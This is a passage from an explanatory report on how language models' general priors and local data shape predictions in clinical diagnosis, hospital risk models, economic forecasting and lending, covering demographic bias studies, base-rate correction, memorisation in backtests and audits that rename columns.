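Other models did no better. Among versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, all now old, the highest tau was 0.33 and the median was −0.05. Neither post-training nor further pretraining on medical text brought the rankings closer to real prevalence. The answers also changed with the language of the question. Llama 2 and Mistral favoured Black patients in English and Spanish but white patients in Chinese and French. Answers based on real prevalence would have stayed the same, because the questions concerned the same American population in every language.

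### GPT-4's invented patients and the retests

The best-known early test of a chatbot's medical assumptions is a study of racial and gender bias in GPT-4, now an old model, by Zack, Lehman and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024). They had GPT-4 write short descriptions of patients with given diseases, then compared how often each race and sex appeared with the real frequencies for those diseases. They also changed the patient's race in real cases to see whether GPT-4's list of possible diagnoses changed.

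Hansen and colleagues compared those invented patients with their own text counts. GPT-4 often made associations much stronger than they were in the text. For example, it greatly overstated the share of hypertension, lupus and sarcoidosis patients who are Black, and the share of hepatitis B patients who are Asian. It also overstated the share of tuberculosis patients who are Hispanic, even though the text understated it. The model may have learned strong associations from a few passages, or connected a group to a disease through a third idea such as poverty. Either way, word counts from the training text would not have predicted its answers.

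The evidence on diagnosis and treatment was more mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that Zack and colleagues found GPT-4 less likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients from underrepresented racial groups. The review also cites another study that found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

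In *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2025) repeated both of Zack and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are newer than GPT-4 but no longer current. Each model wrote 100 patient descriptions for each of ten diseases, with an instruction to follow the real racial distribution. All five departed significantly from that distribution for every disease, and GPT-4.1 came closest.

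That result is weaker evidence than it seems that a model learned the wrong frequencies. Each description was a separate request, so a model could match the distribution only by choosing a race at random, with the right probabilities, for each one. A model that had learned the exact figures but always described a typical patient would also have failed.

In the diagnosis experiment, the researchers gave each model ten real emergency cases, labelled the patient as Black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and recorded where the experts' top three diagnoses appeared in the model's list. Ten cases and six pairs of racial groups give 60 comparisons per model. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 had no significant differences, Gemini had 2, Llama had 4 and Grok had 8. With a 5% significance threshold, chance could produce about 3 in 60, so only Grok's count is well above that level.

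Xing and Gouliev then built an agent workflow around DeepSeek V3, with one component that searched the web and another that searched a library of real cases with experts' diagnoses. They instructed the model to give the library 90% of the weight and the web search 10%, but nobody measured how much weight the library actually received. The average difference in rank between racial groups fell from 0.26 places to 0.16, while the number of significant differences rose from 0 to 1. The library held the same kind of material as the test. If the two overlapped, the workflow could have copied the experts' list regardless of the patient's race, and the result would be weak evidence about new patients.

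### When sex or ancestry should change a diagnosis

A doctor can use a patient's sex in a diagnosis without stereotyping. Women are much more likely than men to have lupus, and a doctor who ignored this would make worse diagnoses. Hansen and colleagues point out that this true association becomes harmful if a model treats lupus as a disease that only women have. The size of the adjustment for sex therefore matters as well as its direction.

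In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe 1,000 heart attack patients. It made 92.7% of them men, while about 61% of real heart attack patients are men. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women arrive at a hospital with the same chest pain, and that 20% of them are having a heart attack.

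| How the estimate uses sex | Risk for a man | Risk for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% | 20% |
| Uses the real share of men (61%) | 24.4% | 15.6% |
| Uses the share in GPT-4o's descriptions (92.7%) | 37.1% | 2.9% |

(Each risk is 20% times that sex's share of heart attack patients, divided by its 50% share of arrivals.) If the hospital gives a further test to anyone with a risk above 10%, both patients would get it based on the real figures, but only the man would based on the exaggerated ones.

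The researchers ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model favour its more likely options. This explains little of the exaggeration. If GPT-4o had given each patient a 61% chance of being male and chosen the sex in a single word, this temperature would have raised the share of men only to about 65%.

But a model may not use the same proportions when it diagnoses a patient. Krieger and colleagues also took 50 real patient notes, made a male and a female version of each, and had GPT-4o list ten possible diagnoses 100 times per version. Accuracy differed significantly between the two versions in 11 of the 50 cases, and was worse for women in 8 of those and for men in 3. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general disadvantage to women. For coronary artery disease, the correct diagnosis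 had an average rank of 3.06 for women and 3.03 for men, a far smaller difference than one would expect from the invented patients.

The largest difference was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which had an average rank of 9.1 for women and 6.2 for men. These aneurysms are more common in men, so part of that difference may be justified. A paired audit can show that sex changed the answer, but a hospital has to compare the model's estimates with what its own male and female patients turned out to have to find out whether the change was the right size.

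Ancestry needs extra care because it often stands in for another cause. Suppose tuberculosis is more common in one group because more of its members live in crowded housing. If the patient's record already describes the housing, raising the risk estimate again because of the group counts the same cause twice. A model fitted to enough local records can learn how much group membership adds to the risk once housing is known, which it can't learn from a general statement that the group has more tuberculosis.

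### Correcting a wrong base rate

A model can interpret a patient's symptoms correctly but start from the wrong frequency. There is a simple correction for this, which follows from Bayes' rule in terms of odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the findings are in people with the disease than in people without it. If that ratio is the same in both places, only the starting odds have to change:

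local odds = model's odds × (local prior odds / assumed prior odds)

Suppose a model that assumes a base rate of 10% estimates a patient's risk at 30%, but the rate in the patient's town is 2%. The model's odds are 30/70, or 0.429. The assumed prior odds are 10/90, or 0.111, and the local prior odds are 2/98, or 0.0204. The corrected odds are 0.429 × 0.0204 / 0.111 = 0.079, which is a risk of about 7.3%.

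The correction assumes that people with the disease have the same symptoms in both places, and that people without it do too. Suppose the findings are fever and fatigue, and malaria is common in the town but was rare where the model's assumptions came from. Malaria might then double the share of people without the disease who have those symptoms. This would halve the likelihood ratio, and the true risk would be about 3.8% instead of 7.3%. If local patients tend to arrive later and sicker, the ratio could change in either direction. Adjusting the base rate can't fix this, so the hospital needs local cases with known outcomes.

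The prevalence comparisons by Hansen, Chen, Krieger, Xing and their colleagues all use US figures, so they can't show how a model would judge a fever where malaria is common. English medical text may be an especially poor guide to base rates there.

A hospital usually doesn't know the base rate built into a prompted model's predictions, but it can multiply every patient's predicted odds by the same number, chosen so that the average corrected risk across its patients equals the local disease rate. If the model exaggerates the difference in risk between men and women, this correction won't fix that, because it changes both sexes' odds in the same proportion.

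Fine-tuning can also introduce a wrong base rate. Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B on 5,000 hospital notes to predict death within a year. They sampled the notes so that about half came from patients who died within that time. A model that learned this balance would start from a risk of about 50%. In a hospital where 10% of such patients die within a year, an estimate of 50% from that model should be corrected to 10%.

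The balanced sample makes bias easier to measure because the researchers also made the outcomes about equally common in each group. A perfect model would therefore have almost no demographic parity gap on it. Zhou and colleagues found that models generally predicted worse outcomes for African American patients than for white patients, which real differences in the test data can't explain. Fine-tuning narrowed the gaps on some tasks, such as hospital readmission, but widened them on others, including mortality.

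The correction could also help the fishing lender. Suppose its model uses a 10% default rate for fishermen and estimates one fisherman's risk at 12%. If the true local rate were 5%, the correction would lower his risk to 6.1%, below the lender's 8% limit. However, the lender's 40 loans are too few to establish the local rate.

### Models trained on a hospital's own records

A hospital system with enough records can train a model on its own patients instead of correcting a general one. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) pretrained NYUTron, a small language model with 109 million parameters, on 7.25 million clinical notes from NYU Langone Health in New York. They then fully fine-tuned it on labelled records for each of five tasks, including predicting which patients would return within 30 days of leaving hospital.

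NYUTron had an AUC of 0.80 on those readmissions, about 0.05 higher than boosted trees using four standard risk factors and 0.02 to 0.03 higher than language models pretrained on general or biomedical text.

Pretraining on clinical notes mainly reduced the number of labelled cases the model needed. NYUTron reached an AUC of about 0.75 with 10,000 labelled notes, while the same kind of network without pretraining needed 100,000. Models pretrained on general text did about as well as the one without pretraining. With 1,000 labelled notes, NYUTron also beat a model pretrained partly on notes from a Florida hospital system, although scores at that size varied a lot between runs. The two models were equally good with the full set of about 390,000 labelled notes, because enough local outcomes had made up for pretraining on another hospital's notes.

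The researchers then ran NYUTron on live records for four months. It identified 82% of the 3,271 patients who were readmitted, but only 21% of the patients it flagged were readmitted. Those figures imply that it flagged about 45% of all discharges. The researchers didn't act on its predictions, so the trial can't show whether flagging patients would have prevented any readmissions.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues later built a larger model, Lang1, at the same hospital system (*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, 2026). They pretrained it on 80 billion tokens (pieces of words) from hospital records and 627 billion from the web, then fine-tuned it on five tasks like NYUTron's. The table gives the average AUC across those tasks on records from 2024, which are later than any in the pretraining data.

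| Model | Parameters | Local adaptation | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | LoRA | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | 0.724 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | None (zero-shot) | 0.725 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | None (zero-shot) | 0.595 |

The comparison with Llama 3.2 is the most informative about pretraining, because Llama 3.2 and Lang1 are the same size and had the same kind of fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter model differs from Lang1 in how it was adapted as well as in its pretraining. GPT-4o's score may be too low, because the researchers couldn't see its probabilities and estimated each one from ten sampled answers. None of the general models is current. The researchers were also testing their own model on their own hospitals' data.

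Before fine-tuning, Lang1's AUC on the five outcome-prediction tasks stayed near 0.5, the level of guessing, however many hospital notes it was pretrained on, although its reading comprehension improved. Pretraining on the notes did make fine-tuning more efficient. With 100 labelled cases, Lang1's AUC was 18 points higher than that of a similar model pretrained on published biomedical text.

General models were weak overall, but they predicted death in hospital well. With no local examples, DeepSeek R1 had an AUC of 0.942, less than 0.02 below Lang1's. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because published medical literature describes the signs of approaching death well. Whether a New York patient will be readmitted or an insurer will reject a claim depends more on local practice.

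Pretraining Lang1 took about 30 days on 64 specialised chips and cost roughly $180,000. A hospital with few labelled records may find this worthwhile, but Lang1 scored only slightly higher on average than NYUTron, a model about a tenth of its size.

### Moving a model between hospitals

Models fine-tuned at one hospital lose some accuracy at another, though sometimes very little. The NYUTron study compared hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn and found that fine-tuning on a hospital's own records always gave better predictions there than fine-tuning on the other hospital's records.

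Lang1 transferred well to a Boston hospital. Its AUC for predicting readmissions there was only 0.012 higher when it was fine-tuned on Boston records than on New York records. For Llama 3.2, fine-tuning on the New York records gave an AUC 0.025 higher, probably because there were many more of them. A large set of outcomes from elsewhere can therefore be more useful than a smaller local one.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it would not reveal a wrong base rate. About 11% of the New York patients returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 6% in the Boston dataset. The correction above would lower a 30% risk in New York to about 18% in Boston. This correction may be unreliable because the Boston data come from an intensive care database that may not record every return to hospital. If so, the two datasets define readmission differently, and part of the difference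 in base rates comes from record-keeping.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, studied hospitals within one system. Starting from NYUTron's pretrained weights, they fine-tuned one model on the combined notes of four hospitals and a separate model on each hospital's notes alone, then tested the models on new patients from the following six months. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risks and the rates at which patients returned.

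| Hospital | Training notes | AUC, all hospitals | AUC, own notes | Calibration error, all hospitals | Calibration error, own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Local fine-tuning made little difference to ranking at the two large hospitals. It helped most at Hospital 4, which had supplied only 2% of the combined notes and so had little influence on the shared model. The 40 fishermen among a lender's 50,000 loans likewise have little influence on the lender's model. Calibration also improved most at the two small hospitals.

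Hospital 4's results are uncertain. If the hospital produced notes at a steady rate, the six-month test contained only about 250 of them, with fewer than 40 readmissions. A sample that small leaves each AUC uncertain by about 0.05, almost as much as the improvement. Even the higher AUC is too low to be very useful.

Rahman and colleagues also added similar notes from the other hospitals, which gave Hospital 4 more than 107,000 training notes. Its AUC rose from 0.709 to 0.748 on patients from the same years as the training data, but did not improve on later patients, where it was 0.500. A hospital that tested only on records from the training years would have expected the extra notes to help.

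A different base rate can't explain the shared model's failure at Hospital 4. The readmission rate there was 14.4%, almost the same as the 14.8% at Hospital 1, so correcting for the base rate would have barely changed the model's predictions. The relationship between the notes and a patient's risk may have differed between the hospitals or changed over time, and the model could learn that only from recent outcomes at Hospital 4.

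## Forecasting: remembered outcomes and general base rates

Pretrained knowledge can override local data in a forecasting model in two ways. The pretraining data may include the outcome, so that the model recalls it instead of predicting it from the local data. Or the model may apply a pattern typical of similar series, such as a return to normal after a bad year, even if the local series behaves differently.

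Suppose the fishing lender gives a model its records up to 2019 and has it predict defaults in 2020. This is a backtest, meaning a test on a past period. The pretraining text doesn't include the lender's own outcomes, but it does cover the pandemic, so a model that predicts a bad 2020 may look skilful. This advantage disappears in real use because pretraining text can't cover events that haven't happened yet. General patterns learned in pretraining, such as base rates, still affect real forecasts as much as backtests.

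### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prompted GPT-4o for economic figures from before and after its cutoff of October 2023.

| Figure requested | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
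| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| The same, given the two previous closes | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| Direction of the daily change, given the two previous closes | 80.8% correct | 54.4% correct |

When the prompt included no recent prices, the model's forecasts for dates after the cutoff were almost always too low. They were probably based on price levels from its training period, while the market had risen since.

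The last two rows show how a poorly chosen measure can hide memorisation. When the prompt included the two previous closes, the average error barely changed at the cutoff, because a share index usually closes near the previous day's level. The direction of the change is much harder to guess, and the model's accuracy in predicting it fell almost to chance after the cutoff.

Memory was strongest for prominent series. Over the ten years before the cutoff, GPT-4o's average error for month-end share prices was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest.

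Stated cutoffs are also approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. The model then gave the correct date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that month, although it could have guessed the date from earlier news. They suggest testing on events at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or only on those after the model's release.

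### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

Few events are recent enough for such tests, so researchers often tell a model to ignore everything after some earlier date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010, then asked it for GDP growth in each quarter. When this limit appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message), the average error was 0.05 points for quarters after 2010, smaller than the 0.11 points for quarters through 2010.

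When the user's message repeated the limit, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 forbidden quarters, and its average error on the other 13 was 0.59 points. So the wording of the prompt matters a lot. But the larger error doesn't prove that the model had stopped using its memory, because it could have recalled the correct figures and altered them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the same idea on nine prompted models, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The models did much better on events from before their training cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because the training text contained so much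 about elections.

The later questions might simply have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions about the last quarter of 2024, which fell mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen answered, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 against 0.23. This is good evidence that memory caused much of the gap, though the comparison covers only two models.

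Reading a model's written reasoning would not have revealed the problem. With the instruction in place, over 98% of the reasoning texts did not refer to later events, yet the forecasts for past events were still too good.

### Disguised companies and false dates

Hiding names and dates is another common precaution. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, places, numbers and dates from the opening statements of companies' earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and the exact quarter for 93% of Apple's calls, but only 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's. Similarly, a lender that deletes "2020" from a loan file may leave in a note about a pandemic payment holiday, which reveals the year.

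Giving a model a false date can test whether it forecasts from memory, without hiding any data from it. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) gave three open models the current US interest rate, economic growth and inflation and had them forecast each a year ahead. The prompt had two versions with identical figures, one with the real date and the other dated February 2030. Both included an instruction to use no knowledge from the three years before the real date or from any time after it. A model that followed this instruction should have made the same forecasts in both versions.

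All three models failed, most visibly around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The date mattered even between two quarters with similar figures.

| Real date | Interest rate | Growth | Inflation | Effect of giving the real date instead of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 1% | 0.8% | 3.7% | Lower forecasts for all three |
| May 2021 | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | Higher forecasts for growth |

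With the 2008 date, the models usually described the start of a recession, and with the 2021 date they recognised a recovery from the pandemic. With the 2030 date, they had only the figures and general economic patterns to go on, and they treated inflation as the greater danger when given the 2008 figures. Their responses with the 2030 date may be closer to how they would respond to the next crisis.

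Models might also react to dates for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the future date up to 2035. In most cases, this changed the forecasts much less than switching between the real and false dates did. The test shows that a model used forbidden knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much more accurate this made the forecasts.

In a second version, the models could use everything known up to the real date, and they failed again. This was partly because they had information about the pandemic, as any economist did in May 2021. But a model used next year will not have been trained on text about next year's conditions, so a backtest can overstate its accuracy even when the model has no information about the future. Adding current news to the prompt would supply some of the missing information.

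### Leaks in the design of a backtest

A question can reveal its own answer if the model knows when it is being tested. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away.

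Search tools also leak later information, even when the user restricts them to old pages. Web pages change without their dates changing, and today's search engines rank old pages using what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute.

Fine-tuning can also leak information if the lender splits its loans into training and test sets at random. The training set then includes some loans that failed in 2020, so the model learns that 2020 was a bad year before the lender tests it on other loans from that year. The lender should instead train only on outcomes it knew before the test period began. It can avoid nearly all of these problems by recording forecasts now and waiting for the results, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does with economic indicators.

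### Models trained only on earlier text

Some researchers keep later knowledge out of a model by never training on it. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models rated 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price.

When each model rated only headlines from the year after its cutoff, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference was 0.330 percentage points. Knowledge of the future therefore seems to have increased the apparent effect by about 17%.

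Yan and colleagues emphasise a much larger "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points, from a regression that tests whether the later model's ratings predict returns once the earlier model's ratings are included. Two models with no knowledge of the future could pass that test, because each model's ratings would capture information in the headlines that the other's missed. This makes the direct comparison easier to interpret.

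Limiting the training text can also make a model weaker. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained larger models of this kind, with up to 4 billion parameters. They conclude that avoiding knowledge of the future reduces performance very little, but their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven language and common-sense tests, compared with 69.2% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. The two models differ in more than their dates, so the limit may explain only part of the gap. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) treat the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound.

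Limiting a model's training text to before a certain date removes remembered outcomes, but the model still has a prior learned from the text of that period. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, is an extreme example. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. The developers' launch post, *Introducing talkie*, reports that descriptions of historical events were more surprising to the model when the events came after its cutoff, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s.

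### When a general rate beats a short local record

Suppose the fishing lender's default rate averages 6% over the long run, but each year's rate differs from that average by about 3 percentage points, independently of the year before. The general rate is 8%. Then the fish stock collapses, and the long-run local average rises to 15%. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, in percentage points, of three forecasts for the following year.

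| Forecast | Usual conditions | One year after the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| The general rate of 8% | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Last year's local rate | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| The average of the last five local rates | 3.3 | 7.9 |

In usual conditions, the general rate predicts better than a single local year, even though it is 2 points too high, because one year's rate varies so much by chance. An average of five local years predicts better than either. After the collapse, the general rate makes forecasts worse, and so does the five-year average, because four of its five years predate the collapse.

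The lender therefore has to judge whether a bad year is a temporary swing or a lasting change. Using the general rate corrects for a temporary swing but delays recognition of a lasting change. One bad year isn't enough to tell which it is, but news of the collapse might be, and a language model could use that news if the lender put it in the prompt.

### Using LoRA to correct a forecasting habit

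A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a temporary swing as lasting. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found this habit in Qwen3-32B and used LoRA to reduce it. They generated artificial series in which

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

with shocks of a typical size of 20. The best forecast is ρ times the current value. If ρ is 0, the series has no memory and the best forecast is always 0. If ρ is 1, changes last, and the best forecast is the current value.

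They showed the model 40 past values and had it forecast the next two. They fine-tuned it on about 30,000 examples with the ideal forecast as the answer. The table compares the spread (standard deviation) of the model's forecasts for the next value with the spread of ideal forecasts, calculated from the formula.

| ρ | Ideal forecasts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
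| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the forecasts varied about as much as the series themselves, which is consistent with the model mostly repeating the latest value. The prompt may have encouraged this by having the model forecast the change from that value rather than the next value itself. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" made almost no difference. An explicit warning against extending recent trends reduced the overreaction but did not remove it.

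Fine-tuning removed most of the overreaction. Where the correct forecast was always 0, the model's forecasts kept about a fifth of their original spread. Gao and colleagues report that the overreaction was no longer statistically significant, but their measure understates how much remained. It relates each forecast's error to how far the model had revised its forecast from the previous round, so errors in the earlier forecast can hide errors in the later one. The earlier forecasts, made two steps ahead, were still poor after fine-tuning. For the series with no memory, they varied less, but their average rose from 3.0 to 6.0, further from the correct value of 0.

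The researchers then fine-tuned the model to forecast the monthly returns of large US companies. They trained it on returns from 2001 to 2011, used returns from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024. Each prompt contained twelve monthly returns, with no company name or date.

| | Actual returns | Forecasts before fine-tuning | Forecasts after fine-tuning |
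|---|---|---|---|
| Change for each extra point of return in the latest month | −0.05 | +0.39 | −0.12 |
| Average monthly return | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.9% |

The original model predicted that good months would continue, but they were followed by slightly weaker ones. After fine-tuning, it predicted reversals instead, but the predicted reversals were too large, perhaps because reversals were stronger in the training years. Fine-tuning also raised the average forecast to 2.9% a month, or about 41% a year, when the actual average was about 14% a year. The ranking of companies improved, with higher forecasts now going with higher returns instead of lower ones, but the forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

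This is direct evidence that LoRA can change a pretrained forecasting tendency that prompts barely affect. The before-and-after comparison also shows how much of that tendency remained on the same kind of series. But every value of ρ in the test also appeared in training, so the result doesn't show how the model would forecast an unfamiliar series. Gao and colleagues state that LoRA preserves the model's general abilities, but they report no test of this. They also don't compare the model with a simple regression fitted to the same returns, and a lender would need that comparison before paying for the larger model.

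### Models pretrained on time series

Time-series foundation models, such as Chronos and Moirai, learn from large collections of numerical series instead of text. As *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains, such a model takes the history of a new series as input and forecasts its continuation without any change to its weights. Its training data contain no news reports about 2008, but it could still have memorised a public series in that data.

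Foundation models help most when the local history is short. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared them with four classical methods on 30 datasets. On seasonal datasets with fewer than 700 training observations, a foundation model without fine-tuning was the only good choice when less than 20% of the history was available. With more history, classical methods overtook it on half of those datasets.

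The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that it consistently made forecasts more accurate. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), which used records of processes such as hospital billing, found that both LoRA and full fine-tuning usually helped but sometimes made forecasts worse. A lender should therefore compare the original model, the fine-tuned model and a classical method on its most recent months of data, held out from training.

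A forecast that relies on the average can become less accurate as the history gets longer. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the error of a constant-average forecast on financial data with a trend rose from 2.50% to 14.83% as the history grew from 25 values to 509. The error of TiRex, a foundation model, fell slightly, from 1.40% to 1.26%. TiRex evidently followed the trend in the series it was given instead of returning to the long-run average.

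Sudden breaks are harder to forecast than trends. Jetwiriyanon (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT on economic indicators without fine-tuning. The models matched or beat classical models in both stable and volatile conditions. They became less accurate during rapid shocks but recovered faster than the classical models.

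These results don't show how a fine-tuned model would respond to a break. If the lender fine-tunes on ten calm years, its records contain no collapse for the model to learn from. The model might keep the response to shocks that it learned in pretraining, or it might learn from the calm years to expect every bad month to pass.

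## Testing from outside which source drives a prediction

A lender that fine-tunes a model through a vendor's service usually can't see the weights, but it can change the model's inputs, compare the answers and, in many cases, repeat the fine-tuning on altered records. A paired audit can show that a detail changed a decision, but not whether the model learned to use that detail from general text or from the lender's loans. Tests on events after the training cutoff detect remembered outcomes, but not general associations. To tell whether a prediction comes from a general association or from local evidence, the lender needs cases where the two lead to different predictions.

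### Changing the column names

The lender can test for the prior by anonymising names, but has to replace the words in the cells as well as the headings, so that "occupation" becomes "column_07" and "fisherman" becomes "value_17". The predictions that change should be the ones that depend on the prior.

When the local data is in the prompt, a tester can rename the columns in both the examples and the new row, as Ma and colleagues did. A fine-tuned model needs a different procedure because it learned the lender's own default rates in connection with words like "fisherman". Hiding that word only in new applications would remove local knowledge along with general knowledge. The lender should instead fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same records, with codes replacing the words throughout, and compare the two copies' predictions for the same people.

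If the copy with real words gives fishermen an average risk of 9% and the coded copy gives them 5.5%, the words account for the difference of 3.5 percentage points. The coded copy's estimate still reflects more than the fishermen's own records, because with only 40 loans under "value_17" that copy will partly treat those borrowers like everyone else.

Renaming can also change predictions when no prior is involved. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, generated artificial data in which the target was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. They renamed the variables from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on. With ten in-context examples, GPT-4o-mini's average error changed by 82% on one version of the data and by 26% on another. An 82% rise would take the error from 0.87 to 1.59, which is about the error from always predicting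 the average.

Neither set of names describes the data, so this result shows that the model is brittle, not that it has a prior about the variables. The 82% also applies only to prompting. After fine-tuning on 4,000 rows, the same renaming changed the error by about 2%, although other irrelevant changes, such as a new text format, changed it by up to 24%. For Llama 3 8B, tested only with prompting, renaming changed the error by less than 3%.

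Liu and colleagues also ran each unchanged test twice to see how much the predictions varied by chance. In all but two settings, the irrelevant changes moved GPT-4o-mini's predictions significantly more than a rerun did. One exception was renaming after fine-tuning, on one version of the data. A lender needs to run the same check, and should try several sets of meaningless names before it attributes a change in predictions to the prior.

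Column names had little effect in a test by Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), reported in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*. They gave Tabula-8B tables it had not been fine-tuned on, replacing the column names with "X1", "X2" and so on, and the target's name with "Y". The real names added 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy with 16 in-context examples and nothing with 32. But they left the words inside the cells and the list of possible answers unchanged. A model that reads "sun", "rain" and "snow" among the answers can guess that the table is about weather, so general knowledge may still have contributed.

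### Choosing what to compare the real names with

Shuffling column names and replacing them with neutral codes test different things. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, showed how much the results can differ by retesting TabLLM, the method of Hegselmann and colleagues, on nine public datasets. They compared the real names with the same names attached to the wrong columns, and with codes such as "feature_001" that left the rest of the text unchanged. The table shows the differences in AUC with no labelled examples.

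| Dataset | Real names minus shuffled names | Real names minus neutral codes |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | +0.066 | −0.003 |
| Bank marketing | −0.032 | +0.089 |
| Income | +0.139 | +0.074 |
| Average of all nine | +0.112 | +0.088 |

On German Credit, the wrong names made predictions worse, but the right names were no better than codes. An auditor who only shuffled the names would have wrongly concluded that the model's knowledge of credit improved its predictions. On the bank data, the same test would have missed a real benefit.

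Sheem and colleagues call the first difference content sensitivity and the second predictive utility. To measure utility, the comparison must remove only the meaning of the names and keep all other information, its format, the model and the training procedure the same. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, removed the column names and the task description together, and the accuracy of prompted models fell sharply. Without a description or examples, the prompt doesn't specify what to predict, so we can't tell from this drop how much the names alone contributed.

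This problem seems to be common. Sheem and colleagues examined 18 published claims that names or similar knowledge had improved predictions. Only the Tabula-8B test had a suitable comparison, while 11 did not and six were unclear. The exact counts are uncertain because the two coders initially agreed in only 15 of 25 cases on whether a comparison had preserved the other information.

Neutral codes can affect predictions too. Across 24 ways of assigning the same codes to the columns, the measured benefit of real names on German Credit ranged from −0.040 to +0.045. A lender should therefore use several assignments and distrust any difference smaller than the spread between them.

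The study also includes a rare measurement on a fine-tuned model. The researchers fine-tuned separately with real names and with codes, using IA3, which trained about 1 million of the model's 11 billion weights. With 512 training rows, the average benefit of real names fell from 0.088 to 0.007, so the local rows had evidently made up for most of what the names contributed to average accuracy. But two copies with the same AUC can still give different predictions for a rare group, so the lender should compare their predicted risks for fishermen as well as their overall accuracy.

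### Cases where the two sources disagree

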